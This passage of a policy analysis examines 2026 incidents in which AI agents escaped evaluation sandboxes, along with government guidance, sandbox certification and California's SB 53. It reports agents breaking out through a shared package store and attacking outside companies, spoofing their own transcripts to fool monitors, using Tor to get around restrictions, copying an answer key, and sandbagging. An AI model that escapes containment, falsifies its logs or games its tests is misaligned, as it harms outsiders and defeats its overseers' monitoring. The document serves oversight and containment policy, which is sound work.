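This gives people with authority a specific decision to make, which would have been useful at OpenAI, where on-call staff misjudged the June alert. However, the operator's own leadership still decides how much risk other people's systems should bear. One assessment can also cover several runs. This is unavoidable for a contractor that runs thousands of simulations in a few days, but a mistaken assumption in the assessment then affects every run it covers.

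After an incident, operators following practice 7 rebuild the environment from verified copies and fix or report the vulnerabilities the agent used. Before restarting, they confirm that the monitors, logs, egress allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work. They also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's steps. They then document the decision to restart, including the risk they accepted.

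OpenAI's test environment would probably have passed a replay of the earlier attack before the restart on 7 July, because OpenAI had closed the known route. Agents still got out by another route a day later. Checking the monitors might have helped more, because someone would have had to ask why an alert in June had not stopped the run. Practice 7 is a sound minimum for restarting, but an operator could complete every check and still be exposed to an undiscovered flaw.

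The agencies also advise operators to design the recovery from an incident during training so that it doesn't reinforce the actions that caused the incident or teach the model to misbehave in ways that monitors miss. Training strengthens behaviour that earns reward, so a careless recovery could do either.

### Do the practices serve laboratories or victims?

The TechRadar column criticises the agencies for writing from the laboratory's point of view. It argues that none of the organisations harmed in 2026 was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none is part of the guidance's audience. It also objects that the definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads. It adds that the recommended monitoring covers the model, harness, host and network but leaves out identity records, such as those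 showing which account or access token an agent used.

The claim about the audience is largely correct, but the practices do cover victims. Under practice 8, operators notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target. That would include the Modal customer whose application OpenAI's agents used as a relay. Operators also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders, which may be the most valuable help they provide, because only the operator has a full record of what its agent did. Under practice 2, operators set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders.

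A victim cannot enforce any of these practices. The National Law Review summary gives no deadline for notice, so an operator that took 84 days to give it, as OpenAI did with the Australian government, could claim to have complied. The reporting channel helps only a victim that already suspects a particular operator. The practices also don't offer compensation, which voluntary guidance could not have provided.

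The objection about prompt injection has some force. AISI's agents planted hidden instructions for other companies' AI coding tools. If one of those tools had obeyed, AISI would have had a control incident, but the company running the tool would have had only an ordinary cybersecurity incident, because its agent was following an adversary's instructions. The objection about identity is weaker, because the controls include restricting and revoking credentials, and ExecutiveGov reports that the document refers to a separate federal report on protecting identity tokens.

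The document's angle may partly reflect who commented on it. The agencies gathered feedback from members of NIST's AI consortium who belong to Task Group 8, which deals with agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. NIST planned the group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Such a group would have expertise in running sandboxes, but probably few members that have discovered an unexplained intruder in their own databases.

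Most of the column's proposed changes are steps for potential victims to take, such as keeping an inventory of the agents they deploy and recording activity where no agent can alter it. The advice seems reasonable, but it would fit better in a separate document for the organisations that agents reach than in a rewritten guide for laboratories.

### NIST's plans for its general guide

NIST's Special Publication 800-61 is a guide for victims of ordinary cyberattacks. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces it to a predecessor from 1991. The current third revision, published in 2025, is for incident-response teams at any organisation. A company that finds an AI agent in its network can already use the guide, although NIST did not write it with AI intruders in mind.

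The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for building AI incident response into existing doctrine and best practice for the public and private sectors (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). NIST held a workshop on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its summary of the workshop, Internal Report 8621, records the discussion and NIST's next steps and is not binding.

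The workshop took place two months before the Hugging Face breach, and some of the participants' warnings fit what happened. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants said that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use several connected services. They also warned that investigators may struggle to reproduce an incident because an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions. Anthropic had this problem when it reran its research model's attack.

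NIST now plans to update SP 800-61 and is considering splitting it in two. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. Part B, which NIST has not committed to, would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. A failed sandbox could fall under both: the company the agent broke into would use Part A, and the evaluator running the agent would use Part B. Without Part B, the Key Practices would remain the main federal guidance for evaluators, and they cover only training and evaluation by operators of highly capable agents.

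NIST also intends to examine how organisations should log AI activity, and could revise its log-management guide, SP 800-92, as a result. This work could matter as much to outsiders as the incident guide, because a victim that has deleted its logs depends on the operator's account of what happened.

### Australia's guidance on test environments

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. It is also guidance and creates no penalty, but it deals with the test environment itself, whereas the US agencies concentrate on incidents. It applies to organisations that test AI models and agents to assess their cyber capabilities or to build them into cyber defences. It addresses higher-risk tests, in which a model can execute code or use tools, credentials or networks, or the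 tester has reduced or disabled the model's safeguards.

ASD defines "AI testing harness" unusually broadly. Its definition includes the software usually called a harness, along with the controls, monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure used to manage, constrain and observe the model, so it covers most of an evaluation sandbox. This breadth keeps an operator from treating the network as somebody else's concern, but it could cause confusion if a contract made one company responsible for "the harness" without defining the term.

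ASD lists four key actions:

- Model the threats, by working out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.
- Limit permissions, and use short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly.
- Test the emergency shutdown, and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop the test.
- Fix vulnerabilities, and use lessons from incidents and evaluations to improve later tests.

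The second action should prevent cases like OpenAI's shared store credential, which agents used for weeks. The shutdown test is useful, but it would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the staff on call in June could have stopped the run but misjudged whether they needed to.

ASD also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to manage risk. This addresses the Irregular incidents, in which the prompt was wrong about internet access, more directly than anything in the US practices. AISI's experience suggests that clear instructions are still worthwhile, but they cannot replace a closed connection. The warning is also a reason not to treat a model's decision to stop, which Google offered as evidence of Gemini's good behaviour, as containment.

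The guidance excludes production environments, where agents do their ordinary work, which ASD covers in a separate publication. It focuses on cyber capability, so it also leaves out tests of, for example, biological knowledge, although much of the advice would apply to those too. ASD wrote it mainly for senior leaders who authorise and manage tests, such as chief information security officers. The publication covers incident-response planning, but none of its key actions concerns notifying outsiders, which is notable because Australia's Medicare portal was among the systems that OpenAI's agents entered.

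### Britain's advice, and what AISI changed

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has not yet issued formal guidance of this kind. In August 2026 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, responded to the evaluation incidents with a short statement that set no technical requirements for sandboxes. The NCSC wants strong safeguards, real-time oversight and clear plans for responding to the unexpected, and Whitehouse said that detection after the fact would not be enough.

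The NCSC has also given interim advice on AI agents in general, summarised in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. It advises operators to always run agents in a robust sandbox that controls what the agents can communicate with, and to always be able to halt them immediately. If an agent contacts other organisations' systems, the operator should make it as easy as possible for those organisations to identify the source of the activity.

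That last point would help outsiders more than much of the longer guidance, because a victim that can identify the operator does not have to wait for a notification. The operator's network has to enforce it, because a label that the agent attaches to its own traffic would not work if the agent hid where the traffic came from. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that one of AISI's agents used Tor, a service that hides the origin of internet traffic, to get around restrictions on GitHub.

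AISI had its own guidance before the July incident. When it released its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025, it described a system in which senior staff and technical leads chose protections for each evaluation according to its risk. The US agencies now recommend a similar decision by leadership. AISI's system did not prevent the incident because AISI was slow to revisit its decision on internet access.

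On 1 October AISI reported that, with the NCSC's support, it had made the changes it promised after the incident. Besides tightening internet access and monitoring runs live, it had reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments and worked on how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations. It called this the first phase of continuing work and said it could resume "most" evaluation activity.

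AISI has since tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards disabled, on its hardest simulated network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that both models broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never had. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that went out of scope in July. A sandbox that could contain it may not contain its successors, so AISI's assurance needs renewing with each generation of models.

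AISI wants other organisations to benefit from its experience, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It plans to work with industry on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. Also on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that his department, the NCSC and AISI would develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that many of the details are unsettled.

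The European Union's approach to evaluation has so far focused mainly on access. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice. Access determines how well an evaluator can examine a model, but rules about access do not cover how to keep the model inside the test environment.

### What developers require of themselves

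Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are published safety frameworks based on capability thresholds. The developer tests a model to see whether it has reached a threshold, and the result helps determine which safeguards the model needs.

Under this design, the safeguards depend on the result of an evaluation, so they cannot be relied on to protect outsiders while it is running. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework does ask for safeguards during development, but only when a model reaches the highest level, "Critical". Those safeguards could extend to a sandbox once OpenAI has concluded that the model is at that level, but it may learn this only by running the test.

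The frameworks also contain security commitments, chiefly to stop people from stealing model weights. Some of these measures also help with containment, since blocking outbound traffic stops an agent from escaping as well as stopping weights from being copied out. But a company can guard its weights closely and still give a model under test a live internet connection, as happened at Irregular, where Anthropic's weights did not leak.

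More specific rules came after the summer, outside the frameworks. Anthropic announced its changes in a blog post on 31 August, when it lifted its pause on outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes a system that detects when a model tries to escape or gains internet access, immediately blocks the activity and alerts the people overseeing the test. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and uses unreleased models to look for ways out of them. It assigned 150 product engineers to focus mainly on security.

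Anthropic now requires outside testers to commit to running tests in hardened sandboxes without internet access and monitoring them continuously. Before a test, they must have the model look for flaws in the environment under close human supervision. They must also establish whether the task is possible.

The ban on internet access is stricter than the allowlist that the US agencies recommend "where possible", and much easier to check. It also makes tests less realistic, which Anthropic has accepted, at least for now. Anthropic's independent review with METR was still being planned when the company resumed testing. The Key Practices, published six weeks later, make a restart depend on verified containment, so resuming before an investigation ends would not necessarily conflict with them.

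OpenAI has been less specific about outside testers. Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* reports that OpenAI will review its procedures for third-party testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access and what conditions should stop a run. The planned review does not itself set a rule, and its terms suggest that OpenAI may still allow internet access in some cases. Google's public defence of its handling of the three Gemini breaches addressed the model's behaviour and the lack of harm, not rules for containment.

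Irregular has made changes that could benefit all its customers. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, it has also described further work on documenting each set-up, sharing forensic evidence and revalidating its environments. It will need to reconcile these changes with what each developer wants. Under the current rules, Irregular could have to keep Anthropic's tests entirely offline while OpenAI considers a request to run its own tests online.

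## Whether isolation can be measured and certified

An operator can say that it follows the US practices on isolation, but outsiders have no agreed way to check. To certify the claim, an independent body would need a clear definition of what it is certifying, a measurable requirement, a test method, a competent assessor, and a rule for when the result expires.

The agencies advise sending an agent's traffic through a gateway with a strict allowlist "where possible". A certificate based on that advice would have to cover one named environment in one recorded configuration, including every service the environment shares with other systems, because OpenAI's agents left through a shared package store. It might require that no machine inside can exchange data with an address off the list. The test method would specify which connections to attempt from inside by domain name, by numerical address,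 through proxies and through each shared service. The assessor would need to be skilled enough to find routes the operator had missed and have no stake in the result. The certificate would lapse after a fixed period, or as soon as someone changed the network or brought in a more capable model.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a column by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, finds almost nothing that scores how well an individual sandbox contains a model. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attack techniques, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers how an organisation governs risk. RAND's five security levels grade a laboratory's protection against the theft of model weights.

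There is also no established way to recognise a competent assessor. NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a network of nine countries and the European Union. In July it published best practice for third-party evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. Neither document provides accreditation for testing sandboxes.

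### Grading the evidence for a claim

In June 2026, Singh and colleagues published a framework that supplies much of the missing method, although it is a research proposal with no official standing. Its premise is that a reviewer can grade the evidence for a particular claim about a sandbox, but not the sandbox in general.

A claim has a fixed form: in sandbox S, under stated assumptions, the system has a certain property across the scenarios the evaluator ran. Whether this supports a wider conclusion depends on the assumptions, which cover six matters: how faithful the environment is, which scenarios it covers, what the monitors can observe, how far the boundary limits harm, whether the results transfer to the real setting, and who reviews the evidence. The boundary includes access rights, data and operating procedures as well as the network, so inspecting only the firewall leaves part of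 it unexamined.

Singh and colleagues sort sandboxes into five overlapping archetypes: simulations, digital twins (virtual copies linked to a physical asset), security ranges for staging attacks, regulatory sandboxes, and agent-based environments in which a model uses tools. A hacking evaluation usually combines a security range with an agent-based environment. A combined sandbox must meet the obligations attached to every interface it introduces, so an evaluator that adds a package store or a web cache has more to test.

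The reviewer then grades up to fifteen dimensions. Five bear most directly on whether a hacking test stayed contained.

| Dimension | What the reviewer examines | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Network separation, access controls, the reach of credentials, ways to stop a run | The test network is still connected to live systems |
| Observability | Whether the logs capture the events that the claim depends on | The logs omit what someone would need to explain a failure |
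| Attack and fault injection | Staged attacks with a stated attacker, route and target | Convenient faults replace credible attackers |
| Reproducibility | Whether someone else can rerun the test from the saved versions and settings | Software and services change, so the evidence decays |
| Openness and auditability | Whether a reviewer can inspect the code, settings and logs | Proprietary parts hide assumptions |

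The other ten dimensions are sensing and world fidelity, controllability, scenario portability, timing, network realism, the realism of physical machinery, the integration of real hardware and software, transfer from simulation to reality, scale, and governance records. Several of these matter mainly for robots and vehicles, and a reviewer can leave them out if the claim does not depend on them, but cannot leave out any dimension just because its grade is inconvenient.

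Each grade is Strong, Moderate, Weak, Absent or Unclear, and Unclear counts as Absent when the reviewer decides what the evidence supports. Strong containment requires a tested boundary and a tested way to intervene. Moderate means that the barrier is documented and plausible but the validation is incomplete. The overall limit on a claim D is its weakest necessary grade:

L(D) = min e(d), for every d in Rel(D)

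Here e(d) is the grade for dimension d, and Rel(D) is the set of dimensions whose failure would defeat the claim.

### A worked example with a tool-using agent

Suppose a company tests an agent in WebArena, which provides self-hosted copies of web applications, and ToolSandbox, which provides tools whose state changes as the agent uses them. The agent completes most of its tasks, so the company concludes that the agent can safely operate real accounts.

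Singh and colleagues grade the evidence for that conclusion as follows:

- Observability is Strong, because the company kept a complete record of what the agent did.
- Reproducibility is Strong, because the task suite has fixed versions that others can rerun.
- Containment is Absent, because nothing shows that permission controls would hold an agent with authority over real accounts.
- Attack testing is Weak, because the company left out indirect prompt injection.
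- Transfer to real consequences is Weak, because the company left out actions that nobody can undo.

The dimensions for physical machinery drop out, since the claim is only about software. The result is:

L(D) = min(Strong, Strong, Absent, Weak, Weak) = Absent

Running a thousand more tasks or keeping better logs would not raise this limit. If the company produced strong evidence of containment, the limit would rise only to Weak and stay there until both of the remaining weak grades improved. In the meantime, the company can claim that the agent completes these tasks with these sandboxed tools.

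People outside a hacking test who could be affected by it care about a different claim, that the run stayed inside the test environment, but the same rule applies. Before Irregular's runs, a reviewer might have seen documents describing an offline network. Without a test of the connection, the reviewer could have rated the containment claim Moderate at best, and successfully loading one public web page from inside the environment would have refuted it.

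In OpenAI's case, the outbound controls blocked an attempt to reach the internet, so a reviewer using the framework could have graded containment as Strong shortly before the agents found another way out. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their rule gives neither a probability of safety nor a minimum level of reliability, and they list unknown software flaws and misconfiguration among the risks that remain after an operator applies the recommended controls.

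They also separate outward harm from corruption of the evidence. When Kimi K3 copied the answer key, it corrupted only the evidence. An agent that could alter its own logs might cause both problems, by attacking an outsider and making the run look contained. An assessor would therefore need records that the agent could not access.

The framework defines clearly what would be certified and lists the evidence to collect, but it sets no pass mark, and its authors assigned the example grades themselves. Two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a boundary was Moderate or Strong, and a certification body would have to resolve that before any contract depended on the grade.

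### Scoring the barriers themselves

The TechRadar column favours a narrower scheme, an agent sandbox taxonomy published in March 2026 and still under community review. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host computer, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. 0 means no enforcement, and 1 means the agent can ignore or bypass the restriction. At 2, software enforces a limit that the agent cannot bypass from inside but an operator could change. At 3, the core of the operating system enforces the limit irreversibly, and at 4 the barrier is structural.

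This would have been useful at Irregular. Stating in a prompt that there is no internet connection scores 1 at best. The weakest-link rule is a better way to combine the seven scores than adding them together, because a sandbox with an open network is not isolated, even if its file controls are excellent.

The column also argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the course of the OpenAI incident. That is plausible for the shared credential, which would have scored badly, but less clear for the flaws in the package store, because a score for the type of barrier does not reveal bugs in the software that enforces it.

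### What an evaluator's existing certificates would prove

Several established standards written for other settings deal with containment. Singh and colleagues link the containment dimension mainly to IEC 62443 (industrial control systems), ISO/SAE 21434 (cybersecurity in road vehicles), and guidance on software supply chains. IEC 62443 is a promising model. Under it, an operator groups equipment into zones and identifies every "conduit" through which zones communicate. OpenAI's package store was a conduit in this sense. The standard does not describe what a capable agent might do, so an evaluator would have to add that.

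A customer choosing an evaluator is more likely to ask about general schemes. All of those below are voluntary.

| Scheme | What it covers | Does it require proof that a given run was contained? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 (2022 edition) | How an organisation manages information security | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages AI | No |
| ISO/IEC 17025 (2017 edition) | A laboratory's competence to perform named tests | No |
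| CREST accreditation | A security-testing firm's methods, staff and handling of data | No |
| AEF-1 | An evaluator's answers about testing conditions and conflicts of interest | No, a completed checklist is the evaluator's own statement |

To be certified under ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation chooses which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the risks to its information and selects controls to match. The available controls include separating networks and keeping test systems apart from live ones, so an auditor could ask an evaluator for evidence of both. But a certificate that covered only the evaluator's offices and email would provide no evidence about its sandboxes. The standard focuses on information the organisation needs to protect, so the audit might not consider damage to a stranger's server unless the evaluator had identified it as a risk.

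ISO/IEC 42001 applies a similar approach to AI. Singh and colleagues say the relevant records would include a sandbox procedure, a statement of scope and internal audits. Their mapping uses the standard as a main reference for observability, reproducibility, auditability and governance, but not for containment. An evaluator with a good procedure could follow it in most tests and still connect the sandbox to the wrong network in one.

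ISO/IEC 17025 comes closer to an evaluator's work. Under this standard, an accreditation body assesses whether a laboratory can perform particular tests competently, including whether it validates its methods and controls its working conditions. Those controls are chiefly meant to protect the test result. An answer key on an allowlisted site would clearly be a problem because it would invalidate the score. But planned internet access, as at AISI, might be consistent with the test method even if an agent used it to harass a software maintainer.

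The most useful part of ISO/IEC 17025 for the 2026 incidents may be its rules on faulty work. A laboratory that finds faulty work must consider the effect on earlier results and, where necessary, notify customers and recall the work. At Irregular, this requirement could have supported a systematic search for affected runs once the open connection was discovered. It would not have required Irregular to notify the companies that the models attacked, because they were not customers.

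Accreditation would also require agreement on test methods. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as they move from a single model to several interacting agents, because each step adds sources of variation. An accreditation body could assess how a laboratory checks its network long before anyone agrees how to measure a model's hacking skill, and the network check is more urgent for outsiders.

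CREST accredits firms that perform penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a client's systems, and examines individual testers. If an evaluator held these credentials, they would be evidence that the people designing its attack exercises are competent, but not that an AI agent would stay within an exercise's limits. The evaluator could get more relevant evidence by hiring a CREST-accredited firm to attack its sandbox from the inside and produce a dated report on the routes its human testers tried.

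### Can evaluators write the standard?

The AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1, has focused on evaluators' independence. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's checks leave large gaps. One question in the AEF-1 checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or its direct competitors. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "No", although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

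The answer was accurate but missed an obvious conflict of interest. A containment checklist could fail in the same way, because an evaluator in Irregular's position could sincerely answer yes when asked whether they had configured the sandbox to be offline. It would be better to ask what happened when somebody tried to connect.

AEF-1 also bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but according to Bak-Coleman it does not expressly bar control by a competitor. He cites Goodfire, which OpenAI has engaged as an embedded evaluator and which Anthropic invested in during 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. An assessor that certified sandboxes for competing developers would face the same concern, especially if its report could delay a rival's release.

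The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026 with more than 100 signatories, calls on developers to let independent evaluators examine their operational practices and safeguards as well as their models. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to receive no payment that depends on their findings. Such an arrangement could give outsiders the access they need to properly inspect a developer's sandbox. The letter is not binding and sets no technical test for containment.

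### Do the proposed audit levels reach the sandbox?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a broader form of inspection in January, before the summer's incidents. They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, according to how much confidence an audit can justify:

- AAL-1 represents the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak to the properties of a particular system.
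- AAL-2 gives auditors more access to non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. The proposal recommends this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 would take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and examine its systems and processes more fully. It is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company. It is not feasible either.

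In principle, these audits would cover a developer's own test infrastructure. Their scope includes computing hardware, security, internal use of models and decision-making about safety, and Brundage and colleagues recognise that a model can cause harm without being released. At AAL-2, an auditor could reasonably ask to see OpenAI's package store and the record of June's alert. A contractor's sandbox is harder to audit because the developer is the company under audit, so an auditor might have to get access to Irregular through Anthropic's contract or records.

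However, the levels should not serve as safety ratings for a sandbox. An auditor could establish at AAL-2, with good evidence, that a developer's containment was poor, so a customer who saw "AAL-2" on a report would still need to read the conclusion.

Honest mistakes are a bigger concern here than deception. An audit based on what Anthropic and Irregular believed about their environment would probably have repeated their mistake, without anyone deceiving the auditor. Direct testing of containment therefore matters at every level, including the lowest.

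### A certificate ages as models improve

A certificate describes a sandbox's configuration on a particular date, and the operator may later add a tool, renew a credential or change a firewall rule. Even if the sandbox stays the same, the model inside it may be better at finding flaws than the one the assessor had in mind.

Siddik reports that Claude Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 of the 898 problems in ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI was running when its agents escaped. GPT-5.5 produced 120. Some of the problems involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which ordinary Linux containers share with their host. A model that improves on the benchmark may therefore also improve at breaking out of a container, so an assessor should probably retest the sandbox whenever models improve. The scores do not give a probability of escape, because the benchmark supplies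 the agent with an input that triggers the flaw and a sandbox may have further barriers.

Even a long record without escapes gives only limited assurance. If every run has the same independent chance p of an escape, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator would therefore need about 30,000 runs without an escape to be 95% confident that the chance of one was below 1 in 10,000. Irregular reports that limit for incidents in its advanced simulations. If the chance were exactly 1 in 10,000, the next 30,000 runs would produce three escapes on average.

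Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats the runs as independent trials. Runs on the same network are exposed to the same faults, and OpenAI's agents also shared notes. A new model changes p as well, so the evaluator cannot simply apply the old model's record to it.

Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to every audit finding and withdrawing the finding automatically when a condition no longer holds. They combine periodic inspections with reviews after major events and continuous monitoring for configuration changes. If a sandbox were certified this way, a new model, a new outside connection or a serious incident would suspend the certificate until someone repeated the relevant tests. An automated check could try the forbidden routes before every run, and the evaluator could refuse to start if any of them worked.

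Each run would also produce what SC Media calls a receipt, a record of the version, the configuration, who approved it and what had changed. The receipt could include the evidence of isolation that Singh and colleagues recommend, such as an identifier for the exact software image, the rules in force during the run and a network diagram.

These checks would probably have caught Irregular's open connection, and the receipts would have made the later search easier. The checks would have been less reliable against OpenAI's second escape, because an automated check tests the routes its designers know about. Live monitoring might catch an agent using an unknown route, but the absence of an alert can mean either that there was no escape or that the monitor missed one.

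An evaluator can look for unknown routes out of the sandbox by asking the model itself to attack it, as Anthropic now requires its outside testers to do. The test then keeps pace with the model's abilities. But if the model reports no flaw in the time allowed, one may still exist. The evaluator also cannot assume that the model tried its hardest, since Siddik notes that researchers study sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability.

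The search might also succeed, so the evaluator has to run it inside a stronger enclosure, ideally one with no physical connection to outside networks, and add connections only after testing each. An evaluation that needs the live internet will eventually leave that enclosure. After that, a certificate can cover which connections the evaluator allowed and how quickly it could cut them off, but not isolation.

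## Frontier AI laws and testing before release

A legislature could require containment before there is an agreed certificate. The obvious place for such a rule is a frontier AI law, which regulates the companies that train the largest AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed these laws. They mostly require developers to assess risks, document how they manage them and report serious incidents. They do not describe a safe test environment, so a failed sandbox usually concerns the regulator only if it counts as a reportable incident.

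OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which supervises large AI models for the European Commission, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. California, where OpenAI is based, also had a frontier AI law in force in July, but that law probably did not require a report.

### What California counts as a critical safety incident

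California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Many of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates. While the legislature was considering the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than the 2024 bill that the governor had vetoed.

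A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours, and the report goes to a suitable public authority, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident in four alternative limbs:

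- **Weights:** someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and "death or bodily injury" results.
- **Catastrophe:** there is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- **Deception:** a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to defeat its controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This limb has an exclusion for some evaluations.

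A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's agents evaded control and carried out a cyberattack without oversight, which fits the definition, but the harm was too small to meet it. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and nothing published suggests damage approaching $1 billion. A fall in a company's share value would not count towards that sum. The agents copied Hugging Face's private code, but there is no public evidence that they took OpenAI's model weights, and stealing weights would count only if someone was injured.

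Only the deception limb remains. Without it, if an agent escaped from a test and took over a hospital's computers, the developer would not have to report it unless a patient was hurt or the damage was enormous.

### Does SB 53 exclude evaluations?

California's SB 53 excludes evaluations from only one category of reportable incident, the use of deception to defeat the developer's controls, and the exclusion covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The text therefore does not support KQED's July report that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED's summary of reportable incidents left out the deception category.

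OpenAI's ExploitGym run measured hacking skill. An evaluation designed to elicit deception might, for example, give a model a reason to hide something from a monitor and record whether it does. The exclusion makes sense for such a test. If the model lies, the developer has little to report, because the test was set up to find out whether it would. If the exclusion covered every evaluation, the words "designed to elicit this behavior" would have no effect.

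A developer could reply that telling an unfiltered model to hack invites any kind of attack, including one on the test environment. This argument would be stronger for the April challenge to Mythos, where escaping was the task. It is weak for ExploitGym, because OpenAI had not asked the agents to defeat the isolation.

The exclusion therefore probably does not apply to the Hugging Face breach, but the rest of the deception limb must also be met. The Institute for Law & AI reports that some agents successfully spoofed their own transcripts. Falsifying a record that the developer reads is clearly a deceptive technique aimed at monitoring. The package store exploit is a less clear example, because a model can find and use a software flaw without misleading anyone.

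The hardest question is whether the agents' behaviour demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Of roughly 1,200 agents that got around the measures isolating them from one another, about 700 joined the attack, and OpenAI's monitoring did not detect it. That is evidence that a model could do much greater damage with a different objective. But these agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and an attack on a software company is far less serious than 50 deaths. The statute does not specify what the risk should be compared with. The developer judges first whether the risk has materially increased, and the Institute for Law & AI argues that a developer cannot do so with confidence.

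SB 53 covers incidents involving a "frontier model", which it defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Institute for Law & AI says public data does not establish whether the internal model mainly responsible for the breach meets that threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, but the state might have to show which model carried out the deception.

KQED may therefore have been right that OpenAI had no duty to report, but the law's exclusion for evaluations is not the reason. California's attorney general would have an arguable case under the deception provision and a weak one under the others. Deleting the exclusion might not fix the law, because the harm thresholds would stay the same. In Executive Order N-9-26, the governor asked state agencies to recommend a definition that covers incidents of this kind.

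The deception limb fits the year's other failures even less well, because it requires a model to deceive the developer in a way aimed at the developer's own controls. In Irregular's environments, the models did not need to deceive Anthropic to reach the internet, because the connection was open. One of AISI's agents did disguise its earlier activity, but it was misleading an open-source project. If a model deceived only a contractor's monitors, the developer could argue that nothing reportable had happened, unless a court treated those monitors as the developer's. A developer that moves its riskiest tests to a contractor may therefore have fewer incidents to report.

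### Duties before anything goes wrong

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they handle ten subjects. These include using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, securing unreleased weights, and managing catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Isolated test environments are not among the ten. The law does not define "internal use". An evaluation on OpenAI's own network plausibly counts, but a test at Irregular fits the term less naturally.

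The developer must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This is probably the law's most useful provision for sandboxes. If a company's framework promised that staff would try every route to the internet before a hacking test, skipping that check would be a violation even if nobody was harmed.

But the company chooses what to promise. A promise made outside the framework, such as Anthropic's blog post on outside testers, is harder to enforce. SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a developer that sincerely but wrongly said its contractor's network was offline might be protected, depending on what it had done to check.

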